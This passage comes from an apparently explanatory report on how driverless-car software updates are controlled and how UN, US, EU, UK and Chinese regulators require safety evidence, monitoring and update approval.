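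A developer can also restrict what an update may change, as FDA change control plans do for medical devices. Proofs that don't depend on the AI model are especially useful here. For example, the proof for a factory robot's separation distance still holds when the model changes, whereas a proof about the neural network itself would have to be redone.

Someone also has to decide which updates need a full review. Waymo applies its twelve criteria to "safety-relevant" updates. If engineers wrongly judge a change irrelevant to safety, it could reach the road without that review.

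### What regulators require

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two texts setting global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. The texts follow different treaties, and the main regulation is not yet in force.

The UN has now established a global technical regulation. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking. This is the regulation that matters for the United States and China, which don't belong to the treaty behind the other regulation.

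UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members and the United Kingdom. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the regulation should take effect within about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

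Under the new rules, manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, a safety case, a data recorder and continuous monitoring after release. The table compares these requirements with those of the four jurisdictions.

| Rules | Proof | Test results | Safety case | Monitoring after release |
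|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | no | no approval before sale | no | crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| European Union | no | yes | yes, as documents for the approval authority | yes |
| United Kingdom | no | detailed rules still to come | expected for trials | yes, under the 2024 Act |
| China | no | yes, to join a pilot | a safety assessment | yes |
| New UN rules | no | yes | yes | yes |

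American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. A company whose car doesn't meet them can apply for an exemption, as Amazon's Zoox successfully did in 2026. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab meets the standards, according to Bode (2026). States can add their own conditions. California approves where and how each company may operate, and can withdraw part of that approval, as it did with Waymo's motorway driving. This was the company's second halt to motorway rides in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

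The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires "absence of unreasonable risk", with human driving as the baseline. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible limit. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate. To show this from road mileage alone, a manufacturer would need 900 million miles without a death, so approval has to rest mostly on other evidence. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) objects that the regulation is unclear about how to handle harms beyond net accident statistics, which is close to Koopman's complaint.

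The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers counted in average crash rates. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. China allows automated cars through pilots in selected areas. Manufacturers must first pass tests and an assessment, then report on how the cars perform.

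The jurisdictions differ most on updates. Since 2021, China's industry ministry has required manufacturers to get its approval before adding or changing automated driving functions by remote update. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer needs a system for managing updates and must return to the approval authority if a change affects what the authority approved. US federal law requires no such permission, so a company can install new driving software across its fleet overnight, and NHTSA usually acts only after a fault has appeared on the road.
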